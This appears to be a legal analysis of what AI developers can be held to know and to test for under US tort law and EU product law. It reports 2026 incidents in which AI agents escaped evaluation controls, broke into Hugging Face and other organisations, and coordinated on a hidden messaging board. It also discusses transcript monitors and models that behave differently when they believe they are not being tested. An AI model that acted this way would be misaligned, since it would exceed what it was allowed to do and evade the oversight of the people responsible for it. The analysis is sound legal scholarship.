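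The CPSC wrote these rules for products like kites and power tools, and they don't settle anything about AI models. But they show how a rule can make a company investigate without requiring it to search for every conceivable fault. The investigation usually starts from something the company has received, such as a complaint or a test result. The time limit also restricts what the agency can treat the company as knowing. If a developer would need three months of testing to find a disposition, a "reasonably expeditious" investigation wouldn't have revealed it. A disposition that no method can find stays unknown however many complaints the company receives about other things.

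### Unread logs and automated flags

If a model's transcripts contain clear evidence of dangerous behaviour but nobody at the developer has read them, the developer doesn't know about the danger on the strictest reading of actual knowledge. In *Sulyma*, Intel argued that people know what is in financial disclosures they possess. Shearman & Sterling's *US Supreme Court Holds Plaintiffs Need Actual Knowledge* quotes the court's answer that someone unaware of a fact lacks actual knowledge of it "however close at hand the fact might be".

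Constructive knowledge depends on whether a reasonable company would have read the transcripts. If people use a model 100 million times a day, its developer cannot read them all, so developers have automated monitors, often other AI models, score the transcripts and flag suspicious ones. A flag that no person has opened is a hard case, because the monitor is not an employee and the flag has not reached anyone whose knowledge the law attributes to the company. The monitor is not the company's legal agent either. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) explains that legal agency requires consent and a shared understanding between two legal persons, and an AI system is not a legal person.

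A flag may also be weak evidence. Suppose that ten transcripts in a million show a serious break-in attempt, and that the monitor catches 90% of serious cases but wrongly flags one harmless transcript in a thousand. It will produce about 1,009 flags, of which nine are correct. Each flag has less than a 1% chance of being a serious case, far below the "high probability" that wilful blindness requires.

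But the monitor has reduced a million transcripts to about a thousand, which a small team could read in a few days. A developer that pays for a monitor and then doesn't read its flags will have trouble arguing that a reasonable company would have done the same. The CPSC's list supports this conclusion, since flags are much like the quality-control data it includes. If there were a million flags, the developer would have a better excuse, although a court might ask why it hadn't built a more selective monitor.

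### Does training data count as knowledge?

Mukherjee and Chang would go further and use the AI system itself as evidence of what its developer should have foreseen. One kind of evidence is "embedded knowledge", their term for the facts and patterns that a model picks up from its training data. They argue that a developer that trains a model on data reflecting known risks cannot later claim ignorance of those risks. The other kind is the system's own risk assessments, such as confidence scores and logged warnings. They compare a developer that ignores these logs to a drug company whose own clinical data predicted a side effect.

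The first part is too broad as it stands. A large language model's training data includes much of the public internet, so every risk anyone has posted about would count as known to every developer, even though none of those posts would show whether a particular new model had the problem. Mukherjee and Chang acknowledge that courts have yet to work out the precise limits of the idea.

The argument that training data warns a developer of a risk is more convincing when the developer selects or writes the data itself. If a company fine-tunes a model on a few thousand conversations and most of them reward flattery, the warning is specific to that model and someone could find it in an afternoon. Even then, the developer's fault would be failing to examine its data, which ordinary negligence law can already address.

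Logs are a better basis than training data because they record what this model did. Mukherjee and Chang support the argument with *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case about tugboats without radios to receive weather warnings, in which the court held that a whole industry can lag behind reasonable care. They think a developer is in a weaker position than the tugboat operator because the developer already has the warnings and ignores them. That is fair if somebody has seen the warnings, but when nine real flags are mixed in with a thousand false ones, the developer has to do some work to find the real ones before it has a warning.

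A model's predictions of its own failures are even weaker evidence, because models' accounts of themselves are unreliable. If a developer asked a model how it might cause harm and got a long, plausible list, the list would only be a set of possibilities to test.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic knew in 2026

In 2026, several AI systems broke into outside computers during their developers' tests. The dates below show how long a developer can have evidence before anyone there understands it. An asterisk marks a date that comes from a press report.

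| Event | When it happened | When the developer learned of it | When it told others |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research models begin to show the behaviour behind the later breach | May* | Warning signs appeared weeks before the breach,* but OpenAI missed them or did not act | By 26 August |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| Claude models break into three outside organisations during Anthropic's tests | From April* | During a later search of old transcripts | 30 July* |

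OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure, as well as the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The main driver of the incident was an unreleased research model, and the models were running with reduced safeguards.

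Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible and published a disclosure the next day (OpenAI, 2026). According to OpenAI's talk at a security conference, the company learned of its responsibility when it asked for some credentials to be revoked and heard that they already had been (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

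If the relevant fact is the breach, OpenAI told the public within about a day of gaining actual knowledge of it. The dates look much worse for OpenAI if the relevant fact is the models' disposition to break out of their tests. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) reports that this behaviour emerged more than two months before the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

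The law treats missing a sign differently from failing to act on one. If an employee saw a model exploit a security flaw and did nothing, OpenAI knew of that event under the ordinary rule about employees' knowledge. If nobody noticed, OpenAI had at most constructive knowledge. In either case, wilful blindness would require evidence that someone thought a breach was likely and took steps to avoid confirming it. Under a rule like the CPSC's, if a sign had reached a capable engineer three weeks before 11 July, the ten working days would have run out before the attack began.

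Existing methods could have detected the disposition. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) states that the company's production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe. So OpenAI already had a suitable monitor but, it seems, wasn't relying on it in these tests. In the report, OpenAI also promises better alerting and a centralised process for responding to incidents, which is roughly what the Bank of New England lacked.

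The agents had meanwhile used a secret messaging board to coordinate the attack, and METR counted more than 70,000 messages and files on it. Under the First Circuit's rule, if the agents had been employees acting within their jobs, OpenAI would have counted as knowing their plans as soon as they wrote them down. Because the agents are software, their messages were only records that OpenAI might have read.

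Outsiders can't easily check when OpenAI should have noticed. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another independent research organisation, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. So their 91-page analysis doesn't cover most of the weeks that matter for constructive knowledge, and the evidence about May and June comes mainly from OpenAI.

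Anthropic's case is closer to a pure example of unread logs. The news agency Anadolu reported that the company disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations in misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. Anthropic had the transcripts all along, but it had no actual knowledge of what they showed until it searched them. Its first search left out a set of transcripts that contained a fourth case. If a careful company would have included that set, the law could treat Anthropic as knowing of the fourth case from the first search. Otherwise, its knowledge would begin only with the wider search that found the case.

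## What does American tort law expect a manufacturer to foresee and to test for?

In the United States, a person injured by a product can sue the manufacturer under tort law, the mostly judge-made rules on compensation for harm. Judges have long decided what the makers of asbestos, drugs and implants should have known about their products, and they will probably start from the rules in those cases when an AI model causes an injury. Liability depends largely on whether the developer could have foreseen the injury, which depends partly on how the court describes that injury.

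### One accident, two descriptions

In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, Abungu (2026) imagines a hospital that schedules its operations with an AI agent, a system that works with little or no human supervision. The agent wrongly moves a heart patient down the list, and the patient dies. The family would argue, correctly, that any developer could foresee a scheduling agent making a mistake and hurting someone. The developer would answer, also correctly, that nobody could have foreseen the particular way its planning algorithm interacted with this hospital's data.

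Foreseeability can come up at three points in an American negligence case. A judge decides whether the defendant owed the injured person a duty of care. A jury then decides whether the defendant breached that duty by acting unreasonably, and whether the breach and the injury were closely enough connected, which lawyers call proximate cause. To decide breach, the jury considers the whole range of harm that the conduct risked. If two equally drunk drivers head home and one hits a mailbox while the other kills two teenagers, they were equally negligent. For proximate cause, the injury has to be of the same general kind as the foreseeable risk, so a strange enough chain of events can defeat the claim.

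States differ widely in how they decide whether a defendant owed a duty of care. Courts in Arizona and Wisconsin no longer consider foreseeability. Courts in most states still do, and some, such as New York's, look closely at the facts of the individual case. In a state like New York, the developer of the hospital agent might win before a jury hears how it tested the agent.

Abungu wants judges in such states to treat as foreseeable any personal injury that an autonomous agent causes through misuse, misalignment or malfunction. The developer could still persuade a jury that it had taken reasonable care. He argues that opacity comes from developers' choices rather than from the nature of AI. They choose large neural networks over models that people can follow, such as simple decision trees, because the networks perform better. They also choose to let agents act unsupervised. So he thinks it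 would be unfair to accept the resulting unpredictability as an excuse.

This is a good reason to make developers pay, but it is less useful for deciding what they could have known. Nobody can build a decision tree that does what ChatGPT does, so the realistic alternative was often to sell the model for fewer purposes or not to sell it at all. A developer can also know that a model is opaque without knowing which harmful tendencies it has.

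Gabriel Weil, a legal scholar whose proposal Abungu builds on, would apply a similar idea to proximate cause. A developer would be liable if it could reasonably have anticipated the general risk, even if not the specific harm. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) argues that existing law is already close to this rule, because negligence requires only that the category of harm be foreseeable. He thinks this requirement is easy to meet for current systems, which he describes as doing specific tasks and failing in recognisable ways, such as a wrong diagnosis or a car crash. He concedes that future, more general systems might behave so unexpectedly that even the category of harm would be unforeseeable.

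The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face tests that concession. OpenAI's agents were meant to be doing a cybersecurity exercise that did not include attacking another company. But *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) had already described a similar hypothetical case. In it, researchers ask a model to write a computer worm during testing, and the worm escapes the test environment and damages machines around the world. So even a startling incident can fall into a category that people in the field have written about.

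Van der Merwe and his co-authors are less sure than Herbosch about what courts will do. They call foreseeability "somewhat nebulous and pliable" and point out that judges sometimes declare an injury unforeseeable because making the defendant pay seems unfair or undesirable. They also expect states to differ, as states have over gun manufacturers' liability for shootings.

If the risk is described as broadly as "an AI agent may cause harm by misaligned action", every injury from an agent is foreseeable, and foreseeability no longer helps distinguish careful developers from careless ones. A warning in the same words would be useless to customers.

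Courts can partly avoid this by describing the risk in different levels of detail for different questions. A judge can describe it broadly when deciding whether there was a duty, and a jury can still find that a broad warning was inadequate. In *Vassallo v. Baxter Healthcare Corp* (1998), for example, the silicone breast implant maker Heyer-Schulte had warned doctors that excessive stress could rupture the shell and that it could not guarantee the gel would stay inside. It had not told them that normal stress could also rupture the shell, that a rupture could go unnoticed for a long time, or what the escaped gel might do in the body. A Massachusetts jury found for the patient on negligence, and the state's highest court upheld the result.

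A developer that writes "this model may produce harmful output" has done roughly what Heyer-Schulte did.

### The rise and fall of the hindsight standard

The modern rules on warnings go back to the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), an influential summary of the law published by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. Section 402A made sellers strictly liable for unreasonably dangerous products. But comment j on that section required sellers to warn of a dangerous ingredient only if they knew of the danger or should have known of it through "reasonable, developed human skill and foresight". A claim about a missing warning therefore still depended on what the seller should have known, even though the liability was called strict.

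*Borel v. Fibreboard*, a 1973 asbestos case, raised the standard for what a manufacturer should know. The federal appeals court treated manufacturers as experts who had to keep up with the science, and it expected more research for more dangerous products. Clarence Borel had worked with asbestos insulation for more than thirty years, and there was evidence that none of the manufacturers had ever tested what its product did to insulation workers. The court also said that a manufacturer can't simply rely on others to warn it of dangers. An AI developer would break that rule if it left outside researchers to discover its model's dangers after release.

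In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville* (1982), the New Jersey Supreme Court went much further. It barred asbestos manufacturers from arguing that nobody could have discovered the danger when they sold their products. Under this approach, often called the hindsight standard, a court judges the missing warning as if the manufacturer had known at the time of sale everything people know by the time of trial.

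The court reasoned that manufacturers can spread the cost of injuries across their customers through prices, and that juries would struggle to decide what scientists could have discovered decades earlier. It also reasoned that what scientists can discover depends partly on how much manufacturers have spent on safety research, so making manufacturers pay for undiscovered dangers gives them a reason to spend more on it. This last reason applies even more strongly to AI, since often only the developer can test a model before release.

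The usual reply is that liability can't prevent a harm that no research would have revealed. The tort scholars Esper and Keating make a version of this point about negligence. Abungu finds it persuasive but incomplete, because liability might still push developers towards more transparent models or safer designs. A developer that can't find a disposition could also keep its model out of settings such as hospitals.

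New Jersey retreated two years later. In *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984), the plaintiff's teeth had turned grey after she took an antibiotic as a young child. The court confined *Beshada* to its own circumstances and asked what the drug company knew or should have known when it distributed the drug. However, it made the company prove that the relevant information had not been reasonably available or obtainable. That burden of proof would matter a great deal in an AI case, because the developer has the model, the test records and the emails about tests it decided not to run, while an injured user starts with none of these.

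California reached a similar position in two steps. In a case about DES, a drug prescribed to pregnant women, the trial judge limited the manufacturers' strict liability to failures to warn of known or knowable side effects, according to the case database SCOCAL. The state's supreme court agreed in 1988. In *Anderson*, the asbestos case from the Long Beach shipyard, the trial judge followed Hawaii decisions that treated the state of scientific knowledge as irrelevant to any theory of strict liability. The California Supreme Court rejected that approach for failure-to-warn claims in 1991.

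In *Vassallo*, Massachusetts gave up the hindsight standard, under which its courts had presumed that a manufacturer knew every risk of its product. Under the new rule, as Justia summarises it, a manufacturer is not liable under the implied warranty for failing to warn of a risk that was not reasonably foreseeable at the time of sale or that reasonable testing could not have revealed beforehand. The manufacturer must still have the knowledge of an expert in the field. The change didn't help Baxter, which had taken over responsibility for Heyer-Schulte's implants, because the negligence finding was enough to support the judgment.

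### What would reasonable testing reveal?

The Massachusetts court took its new rule from the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998). Section 2 makes sellers liable for inadequate warnings about "foreseeable risks", and comment m explains what that phrase means. The comment is the closest thing in American product law to a general answer for AI developers about what they must foresee and test for.

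American tort law expects a manufacturer to consider the uses of its product that it could reasonably expect, not every conceivable abuse. For a mechanical product, whether the use was foreseeable is usually the only issue, because experts generally know or can work out how a machine may hurt someone. Drugs, medical devices and toxic chemicals are more difficult, since nobody may know how the human body will react to a new substance. In those cases, the injured person has to show that manufacturers in the field knew or should have known of the risk. A manufacturer is not liable for harm from unforeseeable risks.

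The institute then added a condition so that a manufacturer can't avoid liability simply by not looking: "A seller is charged with knowledge of what reasonable testing would reveal." A seller that tests badly or not at all can be liable if a defect in its product hurts someone.

AI models resemble drugs more than machines in this respect, because developers often learn what a model does by trying it. Rane argues in *The Foreseeability Paradox* that people can't foresee harmful AI behaviour by instinct, so its foreseeability largely depends on how diligently the developer investigates. If the law counted only what developers had found, a developer that tested less would be expected to foresee less. Under comment m, the standard is instead what a developer that tested properly would have found.

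The comment doesn't specify how much testing is reasonable. American courts often approach such questions with the Learned Hand formula, which Judge Learned Hand proposed in a 1947 case. A precaution is reasonable if its burden is less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. Herbosch applies the formula to AI and concludes that omitting a precaution is negligent if taking it would not have been unduly burdensome.

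The expected benefit of a test is the chance that the model has the disposition, times the chance that the test would find it, times the harm that finding it would avoid. Suppose a test costs $2 million, and there is a 5% chance that the model has a disposition that would cause $100 million of harm. If the test would find the disposition 60% of the time, the expected benefit is $3 million, and a reasonable developer runs the test. If the test would find it only 20% of the time, the expected benefit falls to $1 million, and the developer may skip it. If the harm would be $10 billion, even a test that would find the disposition only 1% of the time has an expected benefit of $5 million.

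So a bad test for a catastrophic risk can be worth running even when a much better test for a minor risk may be optional. The formula is of limited help, though, because developers rarely know any of these numbers except the cost. A jury will estimate them after an injury, when the disposition looks much more probable than it did before release. Abungu notes that courts are supposed to judge the defendant by what it knew or should have known at the time, but this is hard to do when the injured person is in the courtroom.

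Juries can also look at what other companies do. Courts generally treat a failure to follow an industry's safety standards as strong evidence of negligence, according to van der Merwe and colleagues. A company that meets those standards can still be held liable, as the tugboat case *The T.J. Hooper* showed. Herbosch adds that testers can choose among many performance measures, and that a model can do well on one and badly on another. If leading developers start to publish their pre-release audits, a developer that skips such audits will find it harder to explain why, even if no statute requires them.

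Heyer-Schulte's testing was poor. According to the court's account, reproduced on Justia, the company ran few animal studies and no clinical studies of its implants. When it began using gel from another manufacturer, Dow Corning, it relied mainly on Dow Corning's animal tests, although one of its own scientists thought the data left many questions unanswered. In Heyer-Schulte's own toxicity tests, the gel passed at seven and thirty days but failed at ninety. Nothing in the record showed that the company repeated the ninety-day test, and it kept using the gel. In 1976 it received 129 complaints of ruptured implants, and its president rejected proposed warnings about the possible effects of escaped gel.

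An AI developer could easily produce a similar record by releasing a model that had passed tests on short conversations but done badly on long ones. Before testing long conversations, the developer could have found the problem with more effort. Afterwards, it would have actual knowledge of at least a warning sign, and the cost of testing would no longer be much of an excuse.

The case also shows that a court can be wrong about what testing would have revealed. Mrs Vassallo's experts testified that silicone had caused an autoimmune disease. The Institute of Medicine concluded in 1999 that the evidence did not support a link between implants and such diseases, although implants did rupture and cause other local complications.

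### Why failing to test is usually not a separate wrong

Many American courts do not let people sue a manufacturer simply for not testing. In *Valentine v. Baxter* (1999), another silicone implant case, a California appeals court declined to recognise an independent duty to conduct long-term testing. The jury had already rejected the claim that the manufacturer failed to warn of a known or knowable risk, and the court would not allow a further claim about tests whose results nobody knew.

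On this reasoning, a separate claim for failure to test adds nothing. If the missing test would have revealed the danger, the injured person can already sue over the missing warning or the defective design. A test that would have revealed nothing would not have prevented the injury. A Florida appeals court had reached a similar conclusion in 1991 in a case about a contraceptive device, treating the duty to test as part of the duties to design and to warn.

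This works only if somebody can establish what the test would have shown. Often nobody can, so the injured person loses because she can't prove causation, even though the manufacturer created the uncertainty by not testing. American courts have sometimes handled similar uncertainty differently. Abungu cites *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel*, a 1970 case in which a father and son drowned, unseen, in a hotel pool that had no lifeguard. Because a lifeguard would have been a witness, the California Supreme Court made the hotel prove that the lack of one had not caused the deaths. A court could apply the same reasoning to a developer that ran no tests, though *Valentine* suggests that California judges would be reluctant to.

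This problem may be easier to solve for AI than it was for implants. Nobody could go back to 1976 and run a long clinical study before the first sale. But if a developer has kept a model's weights and a court will order access to them, experts can run the missing test on the same model years later. They would need to restore the instructions and safeguards that surrounded the model and use only methods available when it was released. Because they would know what to look for, they might still quickly find something that a reasonable tester would have missed at the time.

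In important cases, the rule still gives developers little reason to look for dangers. A company that skips its tests and hurts nobody owes no compensation. Negligence law also often excludes purely financial losses. And as van der Merwe and colleagues point out, a company can't pay more than it has, so the threat of a lawsuit is too weak to make it guard properly against a catastrophe whose damages would far exceed its assets.

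Refusing to test can expose a manufacturer to punitive damages as well as compensation. FindLaw's *Documenting A Manufacturer's Design Process* describes a case against the machinery maker Ingersoll-Rand, which had dismissed testing as a "complete waste of time". The court held that a jury could see the company's decision to do nothing as wilful disregard for safety, which can justify punitive damages. But the jury could also find that the company already knew the machine was dangerous, so a developer that has no idea its model is dangerous is in a better position, at least on punitive damages.

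### Warnings after the sale

In *Vassallo*, the Massachusetts court kept a manufacturer's continuing duty to warn of risks it discovers after selling a product. The *Restatement (Third)* contains a similar duty, which applies when (1) the seller knows or reasonably should know of a substantial risk, (2) the seller can identify the people to warn and they probably don't know of the risk, (3) a warning can reach them in a form they can act on, and (4) the risk is serious enough to justify the effort of warning them.

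A claim can fail if these conditions are not met. A Massachusetts town sued Monsanto over chemicals in the building materials of Westport Middle School. According to the law firm Nutter, the First Circuit rejected the claim that Monsanto should have warned the school after the sale, because the school was not an identifiable end-user whom Monsanto could have contacted.

A developer that runs a model on its own servers usually has an account for each customer, so it can show all of them a warning. It can also withdraw the model, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update. A developer that publishes its model's weights is much closer to Monsanto's position, because it may not know who is using the model and can't recall the copies.

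The post-sale duty doesn't normally require a company to search for new dangers. The institute thought constant monitoring of products in use would generally be too burdensome, but that a company may have to investigate if it has good reason to suspect a serious unknown risk. Courts have traditionally required more of drug and medical device makers, who must keep testing and monitoring after the sale. There is a decent argument for treating hosted AI models the same way, since the records of their behaviour are on the developer's own servers and automated monitors can search them cheaply.

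A hosted model may not have a single moment of sale, because the customer never receives a copy and the developer supplies new answers every day. A court could reasonably treat each day's use as a new supply, so that the duty to warn before sale applies again. It could also decide that the developer provides a service, in which case product law might not apply and the injured person would have to rely on ordinary negligence.

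### The chatbot cases

When van der Merwe and colleagues wrote in 2024, it was doubtful that a chatbot was a product. They found little case law on software, and most of it suggested that software was not a product unless it was part of a physical object. The first important decision on chatbots partly supported treating them as products.

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, whose app lets people talk to AI characters, after her fourteen-year-old son killed himself in 2024. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida refused in May 2025 to dismiss most of her claims. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design rather than claims about the ideas expressed in the conversations. Abungu cites the decision as a sign that courts are becoming more open to this classification.

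At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the decision did not settle what Character Technologies should have foreseen or tested for. In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle, which ended the best early chance of a jury verdict on the question. Lawsuits often settle before they can clarify the law.

*Raine v. OpenAI* raises the question of testing more directly. The parents of sixteen-year-old Adam Raine filed the case in a California state court in August 2025. Adam died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4o. He died before the sycophantic update of 25 April, so the case concerns earlier versions of the model. His parents allege that OpenAI rushed its safety testing to launch GPT-4o ahead of a competitor. They also allege that OpenAI's automated systems flagged 377 of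 his messages for self-harm content and that no one intervened.

If the parents can prove the first allegation, they can argue that reasonable testing would have revealed how the model behaved in long conversations with a suicidal teenager. The second would support a separate claim that OpenAI had warning signs about their son in particular. OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025, arguing that he had misused the product in violation of its terms and that ChatGPT had repeatedly directed him to seek help. By the end of 2025, no court had made findings on any of this.

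Manufacturers have had mixed results when they blame the user. In a lawsuit over its Autopilot system, Tesla argued that the driver should have been paying attention. The jury put about two-thirds of the fault on the driver and the rest on Tesla, so Rane's description of the jury as unconvinced is a little too strong. Still, the verdict shows that a user's mistake doesn't necessarily excuse a company whose product made the mistake more dangerous. Under comment m, the question for a chatbot would be whether the developer could reasonably expect people to use it as they did, and it is difficult to argue that nobody expected unhappy teenagers to confide in one.

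### What happens if the developer didn't know

Suppose a chatbot sometimes tells sick people to stop taking their medicine, and a user follows the advice and is badly hurt. The developer did not know the chatbot gave such advice.

If the model advises people to stop taking their medicine in one of every fifty conversations about medicine, a few hundred ordinary test conversations on that subject would almost certainly have revealed it. A developer that left the disposition unexamined has a weak defence, because medical questions are an obvious use of a chatbot. Reasonable testing would have included them, and the law treats the developer as knowing what that testing would have shown. It doesn't matter much whether the court describes the risk as "bad medical advice" or as "advice to stop taking medicine".

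The result is less predictable if the disposition appears only after weeks of conversation, in about one case in a million, and the developer could have found it only with a large and expensive search. Under comment m and *Vassallo*, the injured user must show that a reasonable developer would have paid for that search. Under *Anderson*, she need only show that the risk was knowable, even if the search would have cost more than a reasonable company would spend. So a user in California might win a case that a user in Massachusetts would lose, if the California court counted a risk as knowable when only the developer could have tested for it.

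Now suppose that the model gives this advice only when it classifies a conversation as very unlikely to be a test, and that no existing method could have exposed this. A failure-to-warn claim should fail in both states. If a New Jersey court applied *Feldman* to the chatbot, the developer would first have to prove that the information was unobtainable, and a few clean test results would not be enough. European law has a defence for undiscoverable defects, and it also puts the burden of proof on the producer.

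The user might do better by suing over the developer's decision to offer the model to sick people. The developer may not have known about the disposition, but it knew when it made that decision that its tests couldn't rule out rare or concealed ones. Abungu's argument about design choices is most useful here, because the jury would judge whether the release was reasonable given how little the developer could know. The developer could also have disclosed the limits of its tests. "We have not tested this model in conversations lasting more than a day" is a specific warning about a known gap, and a developer can write it without having found anything wrong.

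## Does European product law excuse a defect that could not be detected?

In the European Union, a person hurt by a defective product doesn't have to show that the manufacturer should have foreseen the danger. Directive 85/374, adopted in 1985, makes manufacturers strictly liable and treats a product as defective if it is less safe than the public has a right to expect. A manufacturer that claims it could not have known of the danger has to raise that as a defence and prove it.

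Under Article 7(e), a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available when it released the product. Lawyers call this the development risks defence.

The European Commission first proposed to make manufacturers liable even for defects that nobody could have known about. Critics replied that such risks would be expensive to insure, which would discourage innovation. The Commission warned in 1979 that without this liability consumers would have to "bear the risk of the unknown". The eventual compromise included the defence but let each member state leave it out of its own law. Mr Justice Burton recounted this history in the High Court of Justice's *A and Others v The National Blood Authority and Others* (2001), an English case about infected blood, and noted that Luxembourg and Finland had dropped the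 defence. A Fondazione Rosselli study for the Commission, under a 2002 contract, found that use of the defence in Europe was still rather limited, so courts had had few chances to interpret it.

### Whose knowledge counts?

The United Kingdom's law implementing the directive referred to what a producer of similar products might have discovered. The Commission sued, arguing that this turned strict liability into negligence. The Court of Justice dismissed the case in 1997 because, according to *Commission v UK*, a summary from the British Institute of International and Comparative Law, the Commission hadn't shown that English courts would apply the UK law in a way that conflicted with the directive.

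The court defined the defence much more narrowly than the British wording suggested. A manufacturer must prove that even the "most advanced level" of knowledge, in any industry, would not have revealed the defect. It doesn't matter what the manufacturer itself knew or what careful companies in its industry usually do. The court limited this to knowledge that was accessible at the time, according to the judgment reprinted by the legal database Lexploria.

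Advocate General Tesauro, who gave the court an independent opinion before it ruled, illustrated the limit with the example of a researcher in Manchuria who publishes only in a local Chinese-language journal. A European manufacturer would not be liable just because that researcher had discovered the defect. But once a single scientist's dissenting opinion circulates, the risk is no longer unforeseeable. Burton later suggested that unpublished research kept in a company's own laboratory might be a better example of inaccessible knowledge.

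Burton's example fits AI well, because developers keep much of their testing research to themselves. If one developer invents a way to expose dispositions that a model hides during tests, its competitors can say that the knowledge was inaccessible to them as long as the method stays secret. Once the developer publishes the method, it counts against every company selling models in the EU, including those that have never tried it. The developer could hardly call its own research inaccessible, although Burton didn't have to decide that point.

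The European rule also helps with a problem in California's "knowable" standard, under which a court might call a risk unknowable because only the developer could have tested for it. Under Article 7(e), the defence depends on whether existing knowledge would have enabled someone to discover the defect. Published testing methods can be enough to discover it, even in a model that no outsider has seen. A developer therefore has no defence if it never looked for a disposition that those methods would have revealed.

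European product law does not excuse a developer that could have found the disposition by spending more, because the court's test doesn't mention cost. Under the American cost-benefit formula, a developer may reasonably skip a $2 million test whose expected benefit is $1 million. In Europe, that calculation would be no defence to a claim by someone the test would have protected. A court might still hesitate to hold the developer liable if the search would have cost more than the model.

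The defence seems to cover dispositions that no existing method could find. But courts have disagreed about whether it applies when a kind of fault is known but nobody could detect it in the individual product.

### Exploding bottles and infected blood

In 1990 a nine-year-old German girl was fetching bottles of mineral water from her parents' cellar when one exploded and glass splinters entered her left eye. The bottler had put its bottles through seven checks, including a light beam and a pressure chamber. The lower courts blamed a hairline crack, accepted that no system could catch every such crack, and dismissed her claim.

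Germany's Federal Court of Justice reversed the decision in BGH (1995). It thought the cause might have been a chip, which would have been easy to detect, but it held the bottler liable for her financial losses either way. The court read the defence as covering only dangers in a product's design that nobody could yet recognise. People had long known that a tiny crack could make a bottle of fizzy water explode. The crack was a manufacturing fault, and being impossible to find didn't make it a development risk.

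The English case concerned 114 people who caught hepatitis C from blood they received after 1 March 1988. About one bag in a hundred carried the infection, and Britain did not introduce routine screening until September 1991. The blood authority knew that some bags were infected, but argued that the defence applied if no accessible knowledge would have let it find the virus in a particular bag.

Burton disagreed. He held that once accessible information reveals a risk, a producer that continues to supply the product does so "at his own risk". The directive's purpose is to compensate injured people, and a producer that can't remove a known danger can insure against it. The defence can cover an occasional fault in a product only until the problem becomes known. Burton thought this was also the main point of the German judgment, and he saw no need to distinguish between manufacturing and design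 faults.

A Dutch court had reached the opposite result in 1999. A patient received HIV-infected blood during heart surgery, probably from a donor who had caught the virus so recently that tests couldn't yet detect it. The blood foundation Sanquin put the risk at one in a million. The Amsterdam court held that the blood was defective because the public had a right to expect it to be completely free of HIV, but it accepted the defence. According to BIICL's *Rb. Amsterdam 3 February 1999, NJ 1999, 621 (HIV-contaminated blood)*, the court thought the defence depended on whether the producer could avoid the risk, as well as whether anyone knew of it.

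BIICL's commentary regards the Dutch decision as wrong. Burton was also unpersuaded, and noted that the parties might never have argued the point. Australian judges took a similar approach to the Dutch court when they asked whether anyone could have detected hepatitis A in the particular oysters that a company sold. However, the Australian statute's phrase "that defect" refers more clearly to the individual item.

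The German and English reading fits the directive's purpose better, since otherwise the defence would protect producers from known risks as well as unknown ones. But these national decisions don't bind courts elsewhere in the EU, and the German judges saw no need to refer the question to the Court of Justice.

### Is a model like a bag of blood?

Copies of a model are normally identical, unlike bags of blood. If one copy of GPT-4o encourages a person who is starving herself, every other copy of that version has the same tendency under the same conditions. Burton could compare an infected bag with the ninety-nine clean ones, but when a model has a dangerous disposition, there are no clean copies to compare it with. In German terms, the disposition looks more like a design fault than a crack in a bottle, so the defence is at least available.

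For Burton, though, what mattered was whether people knew of the kind of danger. Users have seen earlier models flatter them, give bad medical advice and encourage self-harm. A developer that can't tell whether its next model will do these things is in much the same position as a blood service that can't tell which donor is infected.

An injured person doesn't have to show that anyone understood the cause. *Comparison of Civil Liability for Defective Products* describes the risk in the English case as "non-A, non-B hepatitis". Doctors originally used this term for hepatitis C, a name that specifies only which viruses were not responsible. Likewise, a court could find that people knew chatbots sometimes encourage self-harm, even if nobody knew what triggered it.

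A harder question is how broadly a court should describe the known risk. Everyone in the field knows that a new model may have some harmful tendency that nobody has found. If that general knowledge were enough to defeat the defence, no AI developer could ever use it. But everyone also knows that a new drug may have an unexpected side effect, and the defence would be almost worthless if this ruled it out. Simon Whittaker, one of the academics Burton discusses, gave the example of a drug that nobody could test for a certain effect because there was no reason to believe it could have that effect. The equivalent question for an AI developer is whether accessible research gave it reason to believe that a model of this type could behave in this way.

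Few dispositions would count as unknown on that approach, because one published opinion may be enough to make a risk foreseeable, and AI researchers have published opinions on a great many risks. A developer could fairly object that a thought experiment is speculation, not scientific knowledge. That objection is weak once somebody has produced the behaviour in a laboratory, as Apollo Research and OpenAI did with behaviour that depends on evaluation awareness. Such a disposition is then a known kind of danger, even if no method can rule it out in a new model.

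| Why the developer did not know | German and English reasoning | Dutch reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Unexamined | Liable | Liable |
| Findable at a cost | Liable | Probably liable, unless the search was impractical |
| Not findable today, but a known kind of danger | Liable | Excused |
| Not findable today, and a new kind of danger | Excused | Excused |

All of this assumes that the model is defective. Burton accepted that a danger might not make a product defective if the public knew about it and accepted it. In the blood case, doctors knew about the infection but rarely told their patients, so the public still had a right to expect clean blood. Similarly, if an AI developer describes a risk only in a technical report for researchers, the report could weaken the defence by helping to prove that the risk was known, without lowering the safety that ordinary users are entitled to expect.

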